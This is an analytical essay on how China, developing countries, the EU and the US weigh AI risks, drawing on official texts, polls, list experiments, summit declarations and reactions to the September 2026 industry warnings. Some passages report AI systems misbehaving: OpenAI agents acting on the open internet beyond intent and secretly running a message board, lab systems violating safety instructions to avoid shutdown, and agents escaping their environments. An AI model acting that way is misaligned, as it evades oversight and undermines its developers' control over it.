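When American AI executives warned of catastrophe in September 2026, the Chinese government rejected their calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that the government's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

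An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, supports that view. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, summarises the six risks Chen listed on 13 September. The first was political security, including rumours that "hostile forces" could spread with generative AI. The others were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and warfare. Loss of control is not among the six in Martin's summary.

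The next day, the standards committee published the third version of its framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write it under the internet regulator's guidance. Chen had published his essay in the regulator's journal, so AI warnings from a single part of the Chinese state can be about quite different dangers.

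On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster work on AI legislation and on *anquan* (safety and security) standards for the whole life of an AI system. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, the official who spoke, also wanted companies to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To ease the burden, Wang offered transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under lighter rules. According to Sina's news feed, Wang said that there had been several AI safety incidents around the world that year, and that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone.

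The press conference was about new sources of economic growth. The agency had already promised in July to speed up the AI law, according to an earlier Sina report. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, noted in November that China still had no national AI law. The government does have some binding rules. Martin notes that companies must register AI services and pass a security review before offering them to the public.

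### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan (probably a pen name) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

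*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, but the warnings about unintended goals and human survival don't depend on how fast AI improves.

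These official texts differ widely in how directly they address loss of control.

| Date | Text | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First safety framework | AI might compete with humans for control |
| April 2025 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | AI must be "controllable"; no danger named |
| July 2026 | Xi's conference speech | AI must always stay under human control |
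| September 2026 | Third safety framework | Loss of control is a core risk |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | AI could threaten human survival |

The bluntest language comes from a standards committee and a journal, neither of which can make law. Xi, whose words officials have to act on, has been much vaguer. He may be less worried than the specialists, or he may leave the details to others.

### Whether the leadership means it

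A sceptic would say that the *Qiushi* warning is diplomacy. It is one sentence in a long essay mostly about who should govern AI. Qing Yuan wants the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to take the lead, and criticises "certain countries" for export controls and for small groups that exclude poorer nations. A danger that crosses every border is a convenient argument for this programme. The timing was also convenient, since Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen three days later and discussed AI.

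The essay's proposals also don't match its warning. Qing Yuan suggests that countries begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate forecasts, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This may be a realistic way for rivals to build trust, but it's a strange place to start for someone who thinks human survival will soon be at stake. jacquesthibs notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

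Another sceptical reading is that "control" means the Party's control. Rules that keep AI from escaping its operators can also keep it from producing political content that the Party dislikes, and Chen's essay shows that at least one powerful minister gives priority to controlling political content.

But diplomacy can't be the whole explanation. *Qiushi* is a journal for Party officials, so an essay in Chinese there is an indirect way to influence Washington. On 27 November, after the meeting with Trump, *Qiushi*'s website republished the part of the essay containing the warning, without the attack on export controls. Websites often republish articles, but the editors were evidently still willing to publish the warning. The standards committee had also raised the same danger in a 2024 technical document for Chinese companies.

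In the optimistic *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collects statements by Chinese leaders as evidence that they might cooperate. MIRI has strong reasons to hope that China shares its fears about AI. One speaker it quotes feared AI becoming a "runaway wild horse". The *Qiushi* essay instead ends by comparing AI to a prized horse that China must learn to ride.

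That image is probably closer to official thinking than the sentence about survival. In 2025 Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in the Webster and Loke collection that China's leaders saw their competition with the United States as a contest to put AI to use, not a race to AGI. People who don't expect AGI soon have little reason to fear losing control of it. Chinese AI companies seem to be changing their minds on this. jacquesthibs's impression is that they now expect AGI but still don't take superintelligence seriously.

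This evidence suggests that loss of control had become an acceptable subject within the Party by late 2026, and that some people there are sincerely worried about it. It is less clear whether that worry takes priority over economic growth. A rule that cost Chinese companies money to prevent loss of control would be much better evidence of that than another essay. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, but a government worried only about foreign rivals might consider the same limits.

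### What the Chinese public tells pollsters

In polls, Chinese people are among the most optimistic in the world about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. In 2025 Edelman, a public relations firm, found that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

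Few surveys ask the Chinese public about serious danger from AI. GlobeScan's survey came closest, but respondents could take "dangers" to mean anything from fraud to extinction, so even the 27-point gap it found between young Americans and young Chinese is weak evidence of how they view loss of control.

All three surveys were online, and roughly a fifth of China's population doesn't use the internet, so national optimism is probably somewhat lower than in these results.

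Chinese respondents aren't cheerful about everything, though. In S&P Global's survey, they feared for their own jobs about as often as Americans did.

### How a list experiment works

Some of these people may not have said what they thought. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and argued that it can make a society look far more united than it is. A Chinese respondent knows that the state wants AI to succeed and may suspect that officials can see the answers, so "more benefits than drawbacks" is the safe answer.

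A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing which of them did. Suppose a pollster divides 2,000 people at random into two equal groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I took a train last month". The other group sees the same four and a fifth, "I am afraid that people could lose control of AI". Everyone reports only how many statements are true for them, not which ones.

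Because the groups are random, they should own about the same number of bicycles. Any difference in their average counts must come from the fifth statement. If the averages are 1.70 and 1.98, then

share who are afraid = 1.98 − 1.70 = 0.28, or 28%.

If only 13% of similar people admit to the fear when asked directly, about 15% of the public appears to be hiding it.

This method is much less precise than a direct question. If people's counts typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error in this example is roughly nine points either way, compared with about two for a direct question to 1,000 people. Reducing the method's margin to three points would take about 8,500 people in each group. It also doesn't protect the privacy of anyone to whom all five statements apply, since a count of five reveals every answer. Pollsters therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely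 to all be true of one person.

Careless respondents can also inflate the estimate, in a less obvious way. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the short list, where answers run from 0 to 4, and 2.5 on the long one. Because of that difference, the formula counts half of all careless people as afraid of AI. If one person in ten answered this way and the true share among everyone else was 13%, the estimate would be about 17%, and the pollster might wrongly announce that people were hiding their fears.

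### What list experiments have found in China

Chinese survey answers on sensitive subjects should be read with caution, because list experiments suggest that people overstate their support for the government when asked directly. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) found that direct questions overstated support by about 25 points on each of four measures. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that over 90% of people expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments.

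Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on whether Chinese people are hiding worries about AI, but the results on political support give a rough idea of what one might find. For young Chinese to be as worried as young Americans in GlobeScan's survey, 27% of them would have to be concealing the belief that AI's dangers are very serious. That is slightly more self-censorship than Robinson and Tannenberg found on questions about the regime itself. Concealment on that scale is hard to believe, because voicing worries about AI is unlikely to ruin a career, as criticising the Party can. A smaller amount, perhaps a few percentage points, is quite possible.

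The survey by Lundgren and Tallberg is a partial substitute. Respondents chose between pairs of plans that differed in several ways at once, so no single choice revealed whether someone put safety ahead of innovation. Even so, the Chinese respondents showed no clear preference for safety. They could have been guessing which plan the government would like, but one would expect this result if most of the optimism were sincere.

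People can report little worry about AI without fearing the authorities. Young Japanese, who can speak freely, were just as unworried in GlobeScan's survey.

The *Qiushi* essay makes it possible to test whether Chinese people have been giving pollsters the official line. If they have, their stated worry should rise now that the Party's journal has called AI a possible threat to human survival. If they have been giving their own opinions, the essay should make little difference, since few people read *Qiushi*.

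### Growth and the news

The main rival explanation is that Chinese optimism is real and comes from experience. Income per person rose from under $1,000 in 2000 to about $13,000 in 2024. Over those years people got smartphones, high-speed trains and mobile payments, usually while their own lives were improving. Someone with that history might reasonably expect the next technology to help them too.

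Some evidence from other countries also links economic growth to less worry about AI. South Korea also became rich within living memory, and few of its people are mainly concerned about AI. Brazil's income per person, measured in dollars, is lower than it was in 2011, and Brazilians are among the most worried. Japan doesn't fit, because its economy has grown slowly for three decades, yet its people are fairly relaxed about AI.

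Young Chinese are also hard to reconcile with the idea that recent economic experience decides how people feel about AI. They grew up during the boom but are looking for work in a much harder market, with official unemployment among young people in cities at nearly 18% in July 2025. Yet GlobeScan, which was interviewing at that time, found very few who called the dangers of AI very serious. Perhaps a childhood of rising incomes has a more lasting effect than a bad year on the job market.

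People can also be sincerely optimistic because they have heard only one side, and Sanchis found that Chinese news coverage plays down AI's most serious risks. A list experiment could not detect this effect, because respondents who have never come across a warning are not concealing any concern. Economic growth and one-sided news together probably explain more of the optimism than preference falsification does, but no survey so far separates the effect of growth from that of news. Comparing people who follow the same news but whose incomes have grown at different rates would help separate them.

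## How governments that import AI rank its risks

Unlike China's leaders, most governments don't have a large AI industry to protect. In India, Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Gulf, people mostly use AI built abroad, usually in the United States. Third World Network, a campaigning research group based in Malaysia, cites an analysis of August 2025 traffic to the main chatbot sites, in which American models drew about 93% of visits and Chinese models about 6%.

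When these governments speak together, they describe AI mainly as something they could miss out on. In July 2026 Uruguay addressed a United Nations (UN) meeting in Geneva on behalf of the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 100 developing countries, and China. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for money, training, technology and computing power. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up, used almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It also warned of lasting dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on these countries' own national data.

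### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Many of the same governments had earlier signed much graver warnings. Catastrophic risk has gradually disappeared from the declarations of the four main AI summits held since 2023.

| Summit | Who joined | Catastrophic risk in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks include AI that evades human oversight |
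| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | Not one of the five themes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No mention of risk or safety |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also warns of "unintended issues of control". India, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, the Philippines, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all took part. But Britain had chosen the subject, and the countries committed themselves to little by agreeing that a catastrophe was possible.

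The Seoul texts went into more detail. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten rich countries and the EU signed the main declaration, and a larger group of ministers signed a separate statement the next day. The ministers' statement describes loss of control more specifically than anything the leaders signed. The ministers, including those of India, Kenya and Nigeria, warned of AI that deceives people, gets around safeguards or copies itself without permission.

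It is hard to tell how many of the ministers were worried about this. Ivan John Uy, the Philippine technology secretary, said in Seoul that it was crucial to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", according to *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Those were the summit's three official priorities, so he may just have been repeating them.

The Paris summit shifted the focus away from safety. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the themes of the summit's statement as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The statement still called for AI to be safe, but in a list that also included "accessible" and "ethical". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the earlier Bletchley summit as unique in taking seriously the idea that companies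 might succeed in building artificial general intelligence.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) leaves out the warnings found in earlier summit declarations. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", while "voluntary" appears ten times. The closest it comes to a warning is a remark that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better.

Of the 28 countries that accepted a text about catastrophe at Bletchley in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which mentions no risks. New participants therefore can't explain this change.

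The hosts had the most influence over what the summits discussed, and France and India both wanted to talk about using AI. The United States, which builds most of it, helped them. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but they wanted different things, since Britain complained that it did too little about national security. Both later endorsed the still milder New Delhi text. Importing countries therefore helped to move the summits away from catastrophic risk, but they could hardly have done it without the United States. The range of countries attending also mattered, because a declaration that the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine can all endorse will leave out most of what they disagree about.

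### India

India was the first country in the global South to host one of these summits (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration has seven pillars, most of them about spreading AI's benefits: skills, access, science, energy efficiency, economic growth and "democratizing AI resources". The seventh is trustworthy AI. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* links the summit's agenda to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's wish to make AI widely available for solving practical problems. It also says India favours a "techno-legal" approach to AI's dangers, combining regulation with technical fixes.

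Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, called the summit a "grand success". The Indian news channel NewsX reports that he cited investment commitments of more than $250 billion for infrastructure. *From Divide to Delivery*, published by the American think tank CSIS, estimated that India would have to nearly double its data centre capacity by 2026 just to meet domestic demand. For an Indian minister, being left out of AI is therefore an immediate and costly problem.

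The declaration is less convincing on labour. About two-thirds of Indian internet users in S&P Global's survey felt AI could take their job, but the declaration treats work almost entirely as a matter of training. It "takes note" of voluntary principles for reskilling and doesn't mention job losses. India's government appears less worried about job losses than many of the country's internet users, or less willing to say so at an investment event.

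This shows that Indian officials were prepared to give up the warnings to get an agreement about access, but it doesn't prove that they dismiss loss of control. They had signed the Seoul statement less than two years earlier, and a host that wants nearly 90 endorsements has good reason to drop contested language.

### Kenya, Ethiopia and their neighbours

African governments also put development first. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. All the strategies heavily emphasised development. Attention to safety varied much more, and they rated it "low" in six of the 13 national strategies. The table shows the nine countries for which they rated both strategies and public statements.

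| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ghana | Medium to high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

These ratings are two readers' judgements. "Safety" here mostly means disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found almost no sustained discussion of what they call structural risks, which include AI pursuing its own goals, the concentration of power and dependence on foreign technology.

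Kenya's AI strategy shows why long-term risks should not all be grouped together. It lists the power of technology platforms, job losses and "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from a country's data, as problems for government. At least one of these is a long-term danger, though a different one from loss of control.

Recent events in Kenya help explain these priorities. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered audio clips and social media bots inflamed ethnic tensions around the country's 2022 election. Kenya also recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024. That year Microsoft announced a $1 billion digital project in Kenya with G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE also buys American technology, but it is rich enough that it might become one of the foreign powers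 Kenya depends on.

Safety gets a fair amount of attention in the Ethiopian government's strategy but very little in its leaders' speeches. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed evidently considers falling behind a greater danger than AI. Iluobe and Selvan quote his line from 2026, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". He must know that AI does harm. During the war in Tigray, according to Segun and colleagues, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict, while Meta's moderation systems missed violent posts.

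In four of the nine countries, safety was less prominent in speeches than in strategies, and only in South Africa was it more prominent. Specialists usually draft the strategies, and their concerns may often not reach politicians, or politicians may see no benefit in repeating them to audiences that are fairly optimistic about AI. African leaders' joint statements are similar to the speeches. Brookings describes the declaration from a 2025 summit in Kigali, Rwanda, as techno-optimist, with comparatively little on systemic risk.

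### Whether catastrophe is a rich country's worry

Some people think these governments have their priorities right. gentic.news, a news aggregator, summarises an opinion piece in the *South China Morning Post* that calls AI pessimism largely a luxury of the global North. It argues that poorer countries need AI now for farming, medical diagnosis and schools, and can't wait until the technology is free of risk. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu as saying that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people there lack electricity.

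The comparison with a luxury is fairly exact, since economists define a luxury as something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. On this view, a government that can't staff its clinics would be foolish to assign its few computer scientists to a danger that might never arise.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has published a different objection to the focus on future existential risk, which is that AI's present and near-future risks to the global South deserve more concern. Its example is the partly autonomous weapons that richer countries use in the Middle East and Africa. On this view, people in rich countries are worrying about the wrong victims, and that would be true even if poor countries had the resources to worry about existential risk.

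Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa, and that technology companies help create the supposed choice between safety and growth by influencing what governments treat as urgent. Both points are reasonable, but they mainly justify attention to near-term harms, and someone who thinks human extinction is a remote and distracting concern could accept them both.

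A better reply is that people in importing countries would suffer in a catastrophe despite having no say in the decisions that led to it. Segun and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, write that frontier AI's risks are universal and could be more severe where resources are scarce, yet Africans have little influence over how the world manages them. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the case at length in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. For example, a pandemic pathogen designed with AI would spread to countries with few hospital beds and little vaccine production, whether or not their governments had discussed AI.

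However, a country exposed to a danger may be unable to reduce it. If nothing Kenya does will change how a laboratory in San Francisco trains its models, a Kenyan official may protect more people by working on mobile-money fraud. This seems to be the most serious version of the luxury argument, and it depends on how much influence importing countries have. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, think that some, such as India and Singapore, could matter in governing catastrophic risk. India is a huge market for AI companies, which gives it some bargaining power. Smaller states could act together at the UN, and a government doesn't need influence over anyone to prepare its hospitals and banks for AI-assisted attacks. These options make the luxury argument a poor reason to spend nothing on catastrophic risk, though it may justify spending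 little.

National income also doesn't reliably predict which governments pay attention to AI risk. Rwanda and Ethiopia are much poorer than Egypt, yet Iluobe and Selvan rated their strategies medium to high on safety and Egypt's low. The Gulf states are rich but have not made catastrophic risk a public cause. The African ratings mostly reflect near-term harms, though, so they are weak evidence on whether concern about extinction grows with income.

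Even researchers who campaign for AI safety in Africa may mean something different by it. A passage by Segun and colleagues headed "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control" covers armed drones, mercenaries and the danger of terrorists capturing AI weapons, but not AI that resists correction. Their proposals include protecting the people most vulnerable to AI's economic effects and testing models in more than 25 African languages. Neither is a typical priority in San Francisco, which suggests that African concern about AI safety is not itself an import, even though Canadian and British aid programmes paid for the work.

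### Few specialists and little access

A government that wanted to assess catastrophic risk would struggle to find staff. Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African states measured, and no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. Kenya, the only African member of the international network of such institutes, joined without having one.

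Researchers also appear to be scarce, since Cecil Abungu, who works at Cambridge, is an author of both papers on catastrophic risk just mentioned, the 2025 African agenda and a 2026 study of safety tests for Africa. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and language models, so few engineers there can learn about frontier AI by building it.

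Politicians may also not know what to ask about AI. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, says that even policymakers in many developing countries have a shallow understanding of AI and often confuse it with ordinary digital tools. It argues against waiting until countries are ready, because AI already influences decisions in their schools and hospitals.

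Nearly every government has trouble getting access to the laboratories. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Most governments in rich countries also lack technical staff who can keep up. But a country with a safety institute can at least ask for a model to test, while one without usually has to rely on what the company publishes.

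This ignorance matters in practice because models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The report's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A tester in California could easily miss it, so the laboratories would also benefit from more specialists in Nairobi.

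### What the UN panel tells governments

The UN now offers these governments a way to learn about frontier AI without their own specialists. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. Eight members come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, while the United States and China have two each. The members don't represent their governments.

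The panel's first report, published in July 2026, says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A ministry with no AI researchers can now find this in a UN document instead of relying on a company or a campaign group.

Governments discussed the United Nations report a few days later in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. Attending was a big change for many of these countries. The UN report cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

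So far, the warning about control doesn't seem to have had much influence. The G77 statement welcomes the report for confirming "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries", and lists its findings on the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. It mentions human oversight as a principle but leaves out the finding that methods of control are lacking. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* doesn't include loss of control among the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement, which are AI's promise for development, unequal access and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation.

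Diplomats may have picked out the findings that supported what they already wanted. They also had little time, since a bloc of more than 100 countries can't easily rewrite a joint position within days of a new report. A list of agreements also leaves out what delegates argued about. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four official themes. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres put safety and red lines first among his four priorities there. According to the United Nations (2026), Guterres had told governments at the report's launch the week before not to wait, because they would have less say the further AI advanced without shared rules.

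Rich countries still have more direct sources of information. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that in the weeks around the Geneva meeting, leaders of the G7, a club of rich democracies, met with frontier AI executives in Évian, France. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel plans shorter briefs in between, but a government that wants to know whether a newly released model is dangerous will often have to rely on what the developer says.

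## How governments answered the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, some frontier AI developers said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast for them to keep it safe. Most governments rely on these developers for information about frontier AI. People in different countries usually hear about AI risk at different times and from different sources, but nearly every government could read these warnings in the same week.

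### Twelve days in September

On 4 September, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) described research showing that OpenAI's AI agents had acted on the open internet in ways the company never intended. OpenAI then acknowledged this, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026).

Two days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer, because none was good enough at aligning and monitoring them. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He agreed with Coxon and put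 the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

The chief executives spoke next. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) highlighted Amodei's most alarming claim, that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

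Amodei wanted rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly and let outside evaluators work in-house. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei also wanted an antitrust exemption from Washington, because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking the law. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, saying competition already gave laboratories a reason to build safely.

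Neither Amodei nor Altman called for AI development to stop. Amodei wrote that "progress will still seem fast", and Altman posted on 14 September that by "pace" he did not mean "stop". According to *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, Altman thought that companies should first do what they could themselves, and that they needed governments mainly for international coordination.

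Politicians had some reason to be suspicious. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning about how powerful a product has become can also advertise it, although AI shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, remarked that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to argue for the opposite.

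### Why some shocks reach the agenda

A *focusing event* is a sudden, widely reported event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such events in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined them as fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest worse harm to come, that affect a particular place or group, and that the public learns about at about the same time as officials. Officials therefore have no time to agree among themselves on what the problem is, or whether there is one.

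One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had already argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. The accident, and the television pictures of oil and dead seabirds, made further delay embarrassing, and the Oil Pollution Act became law less than 18 months later.

Most shocks achieve much less. John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) made the term popular, thought that an event alone seldom changes policy. Somebody must already have a workable solution, and the government must be willing to listen. An event also counts for more if it confirms an existing suspicion or follows similar events. Birkland found that American earthquakes led to serious discussion of building standards because engineers and seismologists had proposals ready, whereas after hurricanes Congress talked mostly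 about relief money. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the industry and its critics each used it as evidence for what they already believed.

Even a shock that gets attention can lose it quickly. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how public alarm usually gives way to discouragement as people learn what a solution would cost, and then another problem replaces the first.

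The events of September 2026 fit the theory only in part. They were sudden, and ministers and voters learned of them from the press at the same time. They also followed earlier signs of trouble, including calls for a slowdown from some employees of AI companies (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). Later in September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after another incident (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

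Nobody had died, and there were no pictures to show on television like those of oiled seabirds after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Only experts could judge how much worse things might get, and the most prominent ones worked for the companies concerned. In these respects, September 2026 was more like the Three Mile Island accident. Politicians who already feared AI had new evidence, while those who didn't could say that the companies were exaggerating.

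### Washington and Brussels

The American government responded first. On 8 September, before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 14 September President Trump said that slowing down was unnecessary and would endanger America's lead. The next day the Speaker of the House rejected a pause, also citing China.

In her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI could make cyberattacks far worse than anyone had imagined, and described AI that improves itself as an increasing danger. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, report that she also mentioned recent incidents of AI agents escaping from their environments. She called for Europe to help "pace the frontier", a phrase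 she took from Amodei. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) told its German readers that she was opposing Trump.

| Date | Who | Position | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | US Treasury Secretary | No pause, because China won't pause | None |
| 14 September | US President | Slowing down is unnecessary and risky | None |
| 15 September | Speaker of the US House | No pause, because of China | None |
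| 16 September | European Commission President | Support for pacing the frontier | A meeting with laboratories; more work with partners |
| September | British government | Against a ban on superintelligence | None |
| 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General | A global framework within a year | None; he can only appeal to governments |

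These people were answering different questions. Bessent and the Speaker rejected a pause, which Altman and Amodei hadn't asked for. The British government rejected a ban, which would go further than a pause. Von der Leyen supported a slower pace, which is compatible with the Speaker's position. The clearest disagreement is between her and Trump, who rejected both slowing down and stopping.

Trump and von der Leyen also drew opposite conclusions from AI executives' calls to regulate their own industry. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and compared people who warn about AI with people who had said climate change would destroy the world. Von der Leyen argued, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Both based their responses on whether the executives seemed sincere and did not try to determine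 how dangerous the models are. Most politicians without technical staff would probably do the same.

### What the Commission promised

A year earlier, von der Leyen had talked about AI very differently. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to capitalise on development of artificial intelligence* summarised her 2025 address as presenting new technologies and AI as a pillar of Europe's competitiveness, and Soares and Jahangir recall that she called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". Within four days of Amodei's essay, warnings from the industry had evidently changed what she was prepared to say in public.

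The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) makes three modest promises on AI. One is to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", wording that leaves the pacing to the companies. Stanciuc notes that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named none of the companies she would invite. Another is to continue working with partners on evaluating models, verification and early warning. The third concerns industrial AI in sectors such as health, transport and farming, and does not address AI's dangers.

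The same document shows a firmer commitment to protecting children. The Commission adopted its proposal for an EU Kids Act on 17 September, the day after the speech. The proposal would bar children under 13 from social media and those under 15 from having personal accounts, and would require platforms to prove that they are safe for children. Soares and Jahangir expected the act to cover AI chatbots as well, which would mean that a near-term harm from AI had led to proposed legislation while loss of control had led only to a meeting.

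That comparison is a little unfair, because officials must have worked on the Kids Act for months and Amodei's essay was four days old. But von der Leyen had a principle available, that companies must prove their product is safe, and she didn't apply it to frontier laboratories. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but complained that Brussels still had no answer for what it would do if nobody could show that a system would remain under human control.

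Von der Leyen also needed a new law less than most leaders did, because the EU's AI Act is already in force. She called the act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". Stanciuc points out that the Commission has enforcement powers over the models von der Leyen was talking about. The list of initiatives does not include an investigation or a formal demand for information, either of which would have been binding. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found her praise for guardrails ironic because he believed the Commission had been working with the technology industry to weaken EU digital rules.

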